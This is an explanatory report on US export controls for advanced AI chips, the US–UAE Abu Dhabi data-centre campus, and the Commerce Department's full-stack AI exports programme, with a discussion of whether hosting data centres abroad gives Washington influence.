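# Full-stack AI exports and the US–UAE data-centre deal

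## Computing power, export controls and the two countries

Full-stack AI exports are sales abroad of complete artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chips, cloud services, data, models, security and applications. The US government promotes these packages both for commercial reasons and to win influence that might otherwise go to China. It also negotiates with partner states over large data centres that would run on American chips. The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is the biggest such project outside the US. The two governments announced it in May 2025, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Chip exports to the campus must comply with US rules, which Washington wrote with China in mind and has rewritten several times since 2022.

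### Chips, data centres and megawatts

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it takes billions of multiplications and additions. AI chips do many thousands of these at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A data centre houses the chips in racks, links them with fast networks, supplies them with electricity and removes the heat. The resulting computing power is usually called "compute".

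Training produces a model's weights. A developer passes huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The chips need very fast links, usually within one site, because they constantly exchange results. Running a finished model, called inference, takes seconds on a small number of chips for each answer. But a popular service gives millions of answers an hour, so inference can use more compute over a model's life than training did. The same chips can do either job, so an export official who approves a data centre meant for serving customers cannot tell from the hardware alone whether somebody will later train a model there. Both jobs also put a copy of the weights on the site, and anyone who copies them obtains the model.

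The industry measures data centres in megawatts because electricity limits how many chips a site can hold, and because the power supply outlasts the chips, which owners replace every few years. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling, so one megawatt runs about 700 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so megawatts measure a site's size but only roughly indicate its computing power. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

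### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of sensitive technology, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and keeps a list of controlled items. An exporter of a listed item may need a licence, which permits a particular export to particular recipients. BIS judges each application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without a licence if the exporter meets set conditions.

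How much of this applies depends heavily on the destination. The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, and one country can belong to several. Group A:5 contains close partners of the US. The D groups cover different concerns: D:1 national security, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Until July 2026, the UAE was in the fairly favourable Group B but also in D:3 and D:4. This meant, for example, that a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to send a drone controlled for missile-technology reasons to the UAE, even for display at a defence trade show, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

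US export controls apply to goods and the technology in them, whatever the seller's nationality. An item of US origin stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so one company in Dubai that passes a chip to another may need US permission. The key provision for goods made abroad is the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to items that derive from specified American technology or software, or from plants that depend on it. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but with American design, software and machinery. A Taiwanese server maker that sells them to an Emirati cloud company can therefore need a BIS licence even if no American firm takes part in the sale. In January 2025 BIS widened the rule for advanced chips to cover every destination, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

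BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore, in principle, rent time on the same chip in a third country. BIS narrowed this gap in the rules only in November 2026.

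The rules can also change quickly, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. BIS issued its main chip rules as "interim final" rules, enforceable before the comment period ended, partly to keep buyers from stockpiling in the meantime, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024).

### How controls on China came to cover the Gulf

BIS issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) summarises its purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. The rule defined controlled chips by the combination of their processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links, which fell outside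 the definition.

The controls had a second gap, because a chip that needed a licence for Shanghai could go to most other places without one, and a trader there could send it on to China. The Gulf drew attention early. In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that the US government had begun to require licences for its best chips for certain customers in other regions, including some countries in the Middle East.

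In October 2023 BIS dealt with both problems. It dropped the link-speed test, kept the China-wide licensing of 2022 and, from 17 November, required licences for advanced chips going to any country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, says the added countries have a heightened risk of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to an unauthorised user or country, and gives the UAE as its example. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, includes all six Gulf monarchies in its list of affected countries: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

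BIS reused older country groups for the chip controls rather than drawing up a new list of places where chips leak to China. The UAE fell under the controls because it was in D:4, a group for missile technology. Reusing the groups was quick and administratively simple, but it put a close military partner of the US in the same class as Yemen and Turkmenistan.

The 2023 rules also require a licence for advanced chips when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another D:5 country, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. The Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company therefore needs a licence regardless of the UAE's place in the Country Groups.

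### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS replaced this patchwork with a single worldwide scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Every export of the most advanced chips would need a licence or an exception, and the terms would depend on which of three tiers the destination was in.

The top tier held 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips under a licence exception in return for written commitments about use and resale. The bottom tier held arms-embargoed countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, for which BIS would presume denial. The middle tier held all other countries, including the UAE, and numbered about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*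 (2025). BIS would presume approval for these countries up to a national allocation and refuse applications beyond it.

Hogan Lovells gives the allocation as 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores close to 15,800, so the allocation equals about 50,000 H100s, which would draw some 70 megawatts. Washington could double the allocation of a government that gave it adequate security assurances. Even the doubled allocation would have drawn only a small fraction of the five gigawatts that the UAE and the US announced four months later.

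Buyers had other routes besides the national allocation. Under an exception for small orders, a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s. A data-centre company based outside the top tier could apply for authorisation to build in one named country, with its own limit. Companies from the US and the top tier had the most generous terms, as they could obtain one authorisation for data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the US and the allied countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep half in the US. For a company with a million H100s, 7 per cent is 70,000, more than the basic allocation of a middle-tier state. The scheme would therefore have allowed large data centres in the Gulf, provided that American hyperscalers, the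 companies that run very large cloud data centres, owned and operated them.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, and BIS would presume denial for recipients from outside the top tier. A middle-tier country that used its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s in one cluster could just about have trained a model at this threshold, taking roughly two months with the chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

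On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The Abu Dhabi campus was announced on 15 May.

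### What BIS has enforced since May 2025

A year after the press release, GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect but that Commerce was operating as if it were gone. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before the decision took effect. Until November 2026, BIS ignored parts of the published text, and exporters had to infer from guidance which parts still bound them.

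The rescission freed the UAE from the national cap, but advanced American chips sent there still needed a licence. BIS had required one since 2023 for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the UAE remained in D:4. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Group A:5 but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips there, except for the Emirati government and a short list of approved companies.

The rules for Chinese companies outside China caused more confusion. The 2025 rule had moved the licence requirement for supplying them with the most advanced chips out of its original section and into the new worldwide provision, which BIS then stopped enforcing. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did, but that bona fide data centres could keep using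 chips they already had until further notice. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls on China, read this as a sign that American firms had illicitly sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad in the meantime. The guidance reports no such sales, but it mentions that companies had been asking whether the requirement was still in force, which suggests that they were unsure.

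BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The new rule refers to SI chips and SI models because an executive order had by then replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the government's vocabulary. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also adds a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and deleted the special export category for model weights. These two choices are less prominent, but they matter for exports to the Gulf.

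### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates with about 11 million residents, most of them foreign nationals. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has nearly all of the oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president of the federation. The country has capital and cheap, plentiful energy, both of which AI companies find hard to get elsewhere. The energy comes from gas, some of the world's lowest-cost solar power, and the four reactors at Barakah, whose combined 5.6 gigawatts slightly exceed the planned size of the campus. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority manages around a trillion dollars by outside estimates, and Mubadala, another state investor, manages more than $300 billion.

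The UAE's relations with the US are based on defence. American forces use Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi, and in September 2024 the US designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 cites this status, cooperation against Iran and the UAE's place as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East as grounds for treating the country better. It also values Emirati direct investment in the US at over $1 trillion. That figure seems too high to be money already invested and looks closer to the UAE's March 2025 pledge to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.

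China is the UAE's other major economic partner. Trade between the two was around $100 billion in 2024, a Chinese state company runs a container terminal at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, has supplied equipment for Emirati mobile networks. These ties have already limited the UAE's access to American technology, as when talks on the sale of F-35 fighter jets stalled in 2021, partly over Huawei. The UAE is also one of the world's main transshipment points, which is why BIS stations an export control officer there.

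The UAE's AI relationship with Washington runs largely through Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the Emirati president. He has been national security adviser since 2016 and chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. He also chairs G42 and MGX, the two companies most important to that relationship.

G42, founded in 2018 and led by chief executive Peng Xiao, develops AI models and applications, runs cloud services through its subsidiary Core42 and is building the Abu Dhabi campus. By 2023 it had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI and had worked with the chipmakers Nvidia and Cerebras, but American officials were worried about its links to China. In December 2023 the company announced that it would phase out Huawei hardware and buy American equipment (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later.

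Abu Dhabi set up the investment company MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, to put state-backed money into AI companies, chips and data centres. MGX has since bought stakes in American AI developers, including OpenAI.

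## What a full-stack export package contains and how it is approved

On 23 July 2025, two months after the US and the UAE announced the Abu Dhabi campus, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad in complete packages. Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", gave the department 90 days to set up a programme. Its aims are to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

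The International Trade Administration (ITA), a sister agency of BIS that helps American companies sell abroad, runs the programme. ITA launched it as the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 and opened applications in April 2026. It has been called the American SI Exports Program since the government changed its vocabulary.

### The five layers

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires applicants to offer a package with products or services in five layers, even if a particular customer later buys only two or three of them. The Commerce Department intends to read the definitions broadly, so a package can consist largely of cloud services and need not include a new data centre.

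The hardware layer covers chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services. Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips, companies such as Dell build the servers, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out computing capacity. A buyer that owns its servers can keep using them if relations with Washington worsen, but it still needs spare parts, software updates from the chip designer and, in many countries, a US licence for the next generation of chips. A buyer that rents capacity avoids construction costs but depends on the cloud company for daily operation.

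Data pipelines are software that pulls records from a buyer's separate systems, cleans them and converts them into a form a model can use. Labelling means attaching correct answers to examples, such as marking tumours on scans, so developers can train or test a model on them. Snowflake, Databricks and Informatica sell pipeline software, and Scale AI is known for labelling. The buyer normally keeps its data, but a ministry that has connected dozens of old databases through one supplier's tools would have to redo much of that work to switch suppliers.

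The buyer can choose between closed models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide over a network, and open-weight models, which it can download. The developer of a closed model sets the price and terms of use and decides when to retire an old version. The user of an open-weight model keeps a working copy whatever happens and needs the supplier mainly for support and better versions.

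Security products control who can reach the models and data, monitor for intrusions and test whether manipulated inputs can make a model malfunction. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike are typical suppliers, and the large cloud companies sell their own tools. The buyer relies on constant updates and has to trust a foreign company with a detailed view of its networks.

Most buyers want applications, such as a system that answers taxpayers' questions or helps a clinic schedule patients. ITA's examples range from agriculture and education to law and defence. Microsoft, Salesforce and Palantir sell such software worldwide, often with local firms that adapt it. Buyers come to depend on it partly because staff learn the product and offices arrange their procedures around it. This dependence may or may not give Washington political influence.

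### Who may offer a package

Applicants form a consortium, a team of companies that can have any legal structure and any number of members. For each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must be a member. One company, the "anchor member", leads the team, submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the US and experience selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign group cannot be an anchor, but it can join as an ordinary member. A company can belong to several consortia.

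The limits on suppliers vary by layer. They refer to "countries of concern", which are listed in the defence authorisation act for 2026 and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

| Layer | Main limits on suppliers |
|---|---|
| Hardware, storage, cloud and networking | US content should make up at least 51 per cent of the value; applicants must disclose products from companies in, or under the control of, a country of concern |
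| Data pipelines and labelling; security; applications | No member may have its base in a country of concern or be under majority ownership from one; no minimum American share |
| Models | US persons must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model; no ownership or control by a country of concern |

The 51 per cent hardware threshold is flexible. A proposal that reaches it "through reasonable efforts" is presumed to have enough US content, but is not guaranteed selection. ITA is not entirely consistent about proposals that fall short. In one passage, the threshold is a requirement unless officials grant an exception in the national interest, while in another, missing it does not automatically disqualify a proposal. Officials probably need this flexibility because Commerce counts value from manufacturing in the US, including American inputs, assembly and related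 services, and many of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Whether a package of such chips reaches 51 per cent may depend on how much of Nvidia's American design work counts as an input.

The disclosure rule for hardware also allows for some Chinese components. Companies from countries of concern cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners, but applicants only have to disclose hardware that such companies supply. A complete ban would be hard to meet because data centres contain many Chinese-made electrical and optical parts.

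A model's developer can have minority investors from friendly states, so MGX's stake in OpenAI is not in itself an obstacle. An open-weight model from, say, a French developer can also qualify if an American-owned company deploys, adapts and supports it. Chinese open-weight models cannot qualify on any terms, even though they are free to download and many American companies use them.

Commerce can make a larger exception for foreign companies it calls National Champion Enterprises. Such a company can provide the largest share of a package's hardware layer, or its models, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that this serves the US national interest, but only in packages for its home country. G42 could therefore supply most of the computing power in a package for the UAE, but not in one for Kenya. An American company would have to be the anchor in both cases.

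### From proposal to designation

The April call was for "pre-set" consortia, which make a standing offer to a whole market and do not need a customer when they apply. A proposal must name at least one target country or regional bloc, identify the foreign competition there and explain which companies will build, own and operate the system. It must also describe the security measures, flag any items or destinations that might raise export-control problems, and list the government support the consortium wants. Letters of intent from possible buyers are optional.

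Proposals go to what Commerce now calls the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the "primary national gateway" for these exports. Officials first check that a proposal is complete, which should take 14 business days. Commerce then has a target of 60 days to consult the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, and to decide whether the package is in the national interest.

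To decide whether a proposal is in the national interest, officials consider whether it follows the programme's rules, how far it could advance the aims of the executive order, what national security risks it carries and how well it handles cybersecurity. There is no scoring formula, and officials can weigh these points differently from one proposal to the next. According to the call, a case is generally stronger where demand is proven and where American involvement could sway a buyer who is also considering technology from a country of concern. But Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market, and there is no limit on the number of packages. A consortium whose proposal fails can revise it and apply again.

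### What designation brings

Commerce promises successful applicants rather little. They receive written notice, guidance on what to do next and a place on a government "menu" of packages that American officials may show to foreign buyers. Beyond that, a package will receive "one or more" of four kinds of help, and only when officials judge this to be in the US interest:

- introductions to foreign governments and diplomatic advocacy for particular deals;
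- a place at official events;
- priority in the review of export licence applications;
- priority referral to federal agencies that offer finance.

None of these guarantees an outcome. BIS can still refuse a licence, and the financing agencies apply their own lending standards. Officials can also back a rival consortium, or a company outside the programme, for the same contract. Press reports have tended to leave out this uncertainty. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, writes that chosen packages "get" high-level government engagement, faster export reviews and financing referrals, whereas the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) lists support that designated packages "may" receive.

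The value of each benefit depends on the deal. Priority in licensing has become more useful since the November 2026 rule extended licence requirements to Malaysia and four other countries. But BIS exempted companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided they meet reporting conditions, so an American cloud company expanding in Malaysia would gain little from a quicker review. A Malaysian bank that wanted its own servers could gain a lot.

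Finance may matter most in poorer countries. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers of American goods, the International Development Finance Corporation can invest or insure against political risk, and the US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. The programme coordinates access to these agencies, which all existed before it, but has no money of its own.

Commerce also practised diplomatic advocacy long before 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits its Advocacy Center with $383 billion in deals since January 2025, compared with $73.4 billion in the same period of the Biden administration. The figures, which cover all industries, show that officials are putting far larger deals through this channel, but not how many of those deals the companies would have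 won without help.

### The first designations

Commerce had received 78 applications when the application period closed on 30 June 2026. Under the published timetable, officials should have decided on all complete applications by about the third week of September. On 16 November, Commerce designated 33 consortia, described as the first group, so some of the other applicants may still succeed.

The 33 consortia have 19 different anchors, and several companies lead more than one consortium, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake, Palo Alto Networks and Salesforce. Armada (2026), a San Francisco company that makes transportable data centres, announced that it had become a "priority team leader", which is presumably another name for an anchor.

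At the same time, Commerce announced a second, "on-demand" track, with applications from 30 November. It is for consortia pursuing a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic application to a hospital group, for example, no longer has to find partners for chips and data labelling first. The change also suggests that Commerce doubts that many customers want all five layers from one team.

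The designations do not appear to have led to any sales by early December. The November announcements list companies and packages but no buyers. It is too early to conclude much about the programme from this, because less than three weeks have passed and governments often take a year or more to award a large technology contract.

### Salesforce's package

Salesforce, a San Francisco company best known for software that businesses use to keep track of customers, offers an AI export package that is very different from a shipment of chips. It is built on Hyperforce, the company's cloud system, which Stan describes as running on American infrastructure. Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in 2025, handles the buyer's data. The models are Salesforce's own xGen series and others from outside developers. Agentforce, the application platform, uses these models to run AI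 agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering a query or updating a case file. Salesforce sells encryption and access controls as part of the same platform.

The bid comes from Missionforce, Salesforce's government business, whose chief executive is Kendall Collins. Salesforce announced in September 2026 that it planned to add OpenAI's models to Missionforce, so a foreign ministry that bought the package might well use OpenAI's models through Salesforce. The ministry would pay for a service and would not need to own advanced chips. Whichever company runs the servers would then handle export licences, so the programme's help with licensing, one of its main benefits, would matter little to Salesforce.

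Salesforce hardly needs introductions either, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A month before its designation, Salesforce (2026) announced an agreement with HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, for up to 15 years and up to £2 billion. The company will move the authority's old systems onto one platform that serves over 39 million people and businesses, with AI tools to assist the staff. This is close to the kind of deal the programme exists to promote.

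### Would the deals happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme might end up approving deals "industry would pursue anyway". They argue that Commerce has left the main strategic choices to whichever companies apply. It has not published a list of priority countries, its criteria are vague, and companies have no public guide to what foreign governments need. The data centre in South Korea that they describe as the programme's first project predates the designations by months, so it cannot have resulted from them. South Korea is also a rich treaty ally with a strong technology industry, so it is unlikely to be where American companies most need their government's help.

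They propose judging a deal by whether it has a serious client in a "swing state", a country that could turn to either Washington or Beijing, and a use that would be hard to abandon later. Officials should also look for real signs that the buyer intends to buy, check the American seller's record and require safeguards against chip smuggling. In a few important cases, they would have the government start the process. The Commerce Department and the Trade and Development Agency would turn a foreign partner's needs into a written brief, American companies would compete to meet it, and the partner would choose the winner.

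Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that their approach has drawbacks. Deals that cannot happen without public support are also the most likely to become "white elephants" with no lasting business behind them. Governments in contested markets often want to keep both powers as suppliers, so they may not welcome an offer that ties them to one.

The Commerce Department's public case for the programme rests on the benefits of exporting AI. William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, argued in the agency's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the agency's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that full-stack exports would strengthen economic and national security and deepen ties with partners. These are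 reasons to want more exports, but they do not answer the objection that the same exports might happen without the programme.

The programme's design suggests a more practical defence. A small government may not know how to combine chips, data tools, models and security from five or more companies, and a package gives it one team to deal with. Chinese suppliers can already offer such packages. Letting companies choose their own markets also makes sense because they risk their own money and know more than officials about what customers will pay for.

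*Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program* (Omaar, 2025), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a more industry-friendly think tank, supports part of each position. Omaar urged Commerce to help companies export and not to act as a gatekeeper. Commerce largely followed this advice, since it set no cap on packages and remains free to support companies outside the programme. But Omaar also asked it to direct resources to priority regions, much as Winter-Levy and Tawil did six months later, and the April call lists no such regions.

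The evidence so far supports the critics' argument about established companies in rich markets, and the Salesforce contract is a clear example. But it is only one contract, and it is weak evidence about a poorer country where a Chinese bidder has state finance. The on-demand track should give a fairer test because each application concerns an identifiable deal. Commerce could record whether there was a rival Chinese bid and what the American company lacked before officials stepped in. Without such records, a long list of signed contracts would prove very little.

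### How the Abu Dhabi campus compares

The Abu Dhabi campus predates the executive order, but it has much in common with a package. It combines American chips with American cloud companies, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its first large part, Stargate UAE. The US government has promoted the campus at the highest level, and both governments present it as an alternative to Chinese technology.

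The UAE campus differs from an export package in who leads it and in what Washington has agreed to do. An American anchor must lead a package, but G42, which is building the campus, is Emirati. Package buyers are customers for a finished service, whereas the UAE is also an investor and, through G42, a supplier of models and applications. Unlike a package, the campus does not have to cover all five layers. It mainly provides computing power, and the companies that use it can decide what to run.

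The bigger difference is that designation offers priority in the licensing queue, while Gulf governments have negotiated over the chips themselves. For example, under an agreement with Qatar of 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. If they drew as much power as H100s, 300,000 chips would need about 420 megawatts, roughly a twelfth of the planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. Newer chips would need more.

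In return, Qatar accepted requirements on physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce compares these conditions to those in its earlier deals in the region. Commerce announced the agreement a week after the first designations and did not mention the exports programme. Direct negotiation between governments evidently remains the main route for the largest chip purchases in the Gulf.

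## How hosting data centres abroad is meant to create influence

Gulf buyers accept American conditions on security and reporting in return for chips, but supporters of AI exports expect more than this exchange. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for spreading the full AI stack abroad so that the US keeps the largest AI ecosystem and sets global standards, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. This aim rests on several causal claims that policy papers tend to treat as one: that customers become tied to American technology, that each sale takes a market away from Huawei, that buyers of American equipment also adopt American standards, that foreign money and electricity relieve shortages in the US, and that Washington keeps leverage over the host country because chips need replacing. Each claim depends on a different mechanism, so they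 need not all be true together.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Most writers on the subject use the theory of "weaponized interdependence", developed by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They describe the world economy as a set of networks in which banks, companies and exchanges are the nodes. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, so a few nodes grow into hubs that others can hardly avoid. Companies build hubs because they are efficient, but a government with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon, either by collecting the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect").

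To do either, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the necessary orders. The US and its allies could both obtain data from SWIFT, the network through which banks arrange transfers, and cut countries off from it. Washington could also obtain data from American internet companies, but it had no legal means of making them exclude another state. Farrell and Newman do not expect the same effects in ordinary commodity markets, where a buyer who loses one of many suppliers can turn to another.

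The theory fits some layers of AI compute better than others. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly 70 per cent of the world market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, and that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent control much of the rest. Advanced chips are also a clear chokepoint. Open-weight models are closer to a commodity, since a user in a dispute with one supplier can download another's model.

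### Who owns the computing power

A data centre's location does not determine who controls it. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, examines how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of its owners and where the chip vendors come from. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can have Emirati owners and an American chip vendor. The Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training models.

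Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined who operates data centres outside the US, using data up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned projects. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5 per cent by value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value and public information on Chinese projects is limited. The operator's nationality matters for influence because a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, so the US government could give orders to an American operator about chips that left the US years ago.

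Lehdonvirta and colleagues tested why some countries host American data centres and others host Chinese ones. They mapped the 316 "availability zones" that the six large American and Chinese cloud companies had in 37 countries as of October 2023. When a country's imports shifted towards the US by one standard deviation, the odds that a zone there was American were multiplied by 1.46. A similar shift in security cooperation multiplied the odds by 1.35, and one in past military disputes multiplied them by 0.67. The researchers conclude that trade and the host government's strategic choices explain the pattern better than pressure from Washington or Beijing.

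The sample is small, and the effects stopped being statistically significant once the model accounted for characteristics specific to each country. Even so, the finding weakens the argument that the locations of American data centres prove American influence. Countries that already trade and cooperate with the US tend to choose American cloud companies, so the data centres would be in much the same places even if hosting them had no effect on a country's politics.

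### Do customers become tied?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports the exports programme, wants it to favour cloud services over hardware sales. Its main commercial reason is "stickiness". A cloud customer pays continuously for computing power, software platforms and applications, and a Chinese rival would have to match all of them. A customer that buys only the hardware can run Chinese software on it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* goes further and predicts that the rules built into the first system will persist long after everyone has forgotten the contract.

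The strength of the tie depends on what the customer does. A laboratory that has written its own programs for Nvidia's software would need months of engineering to move them to Huawei chips, while an office that sends questions to a model over a network might change models in a few days. Many of the customers that American companies hope to win resemble the office more than the laboratory.

G42's history also counts against a strong version of the claim, because Huawei's installed equipment did not stop the company from switching under American pressure. The comparison is imperfect, since G42 was moving to better chips and had Microsoft's investment to help it, while switching away from American chips would mean accepting worse ones, at least for now. But then the quality of the chips would be what kept G42 with American suppliers, and only for as long as American chips remained better.

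Foreign governments try to avoid lock-in. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asia-Pacific delegates in August 2025 that Washington wanted them to have "the AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization" they demanded. IFP proposes to meet this demand with data centres inside the customer's country and with confidential computing, a chip feature that protects data during processing even from the operator. But Stanford's AI institute, HAI, surveyed the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and concluded that they often shift customers' dependence rather than remove it. If so, such products may suit Washington well, though perhaps only until buyers notice that they are still dependent.

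IFP suggests measuring success by contract renewals and by how heavily customers use the data centres. These would be good tests of lock-in. Announced capacity shows very little about it, because a data centre can't lock in customers until it is built. Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly for lack of demand.

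### Does a sale keep Huawei out?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that withholding chips from the Gulf states would drive them towards China (Fast Company, 2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly argues that American leadership in building compute worldwide can crowd out Chinese suppliers. Data from Richardson and colleagues are compatible with crowding out, since only five countries, including Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators. But the two groups of companies may have pursued different markets, with the Chinese ones concentrated in Africa and South Asia.

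An American chip sale to Abu Dhabi denies business to Huawei only if Huawei could have filled a large order there itself. IFP cites estimates that China produced no more than 805,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with perhaps 11 million from American vendors. Supporters can reply that Huawei will have more chips to sell later, and that a customer who buys American chips now will not be looking for a supplier then. That argument depends on lock-in, because owners replace their chips every few years and can switch suppliers each time.

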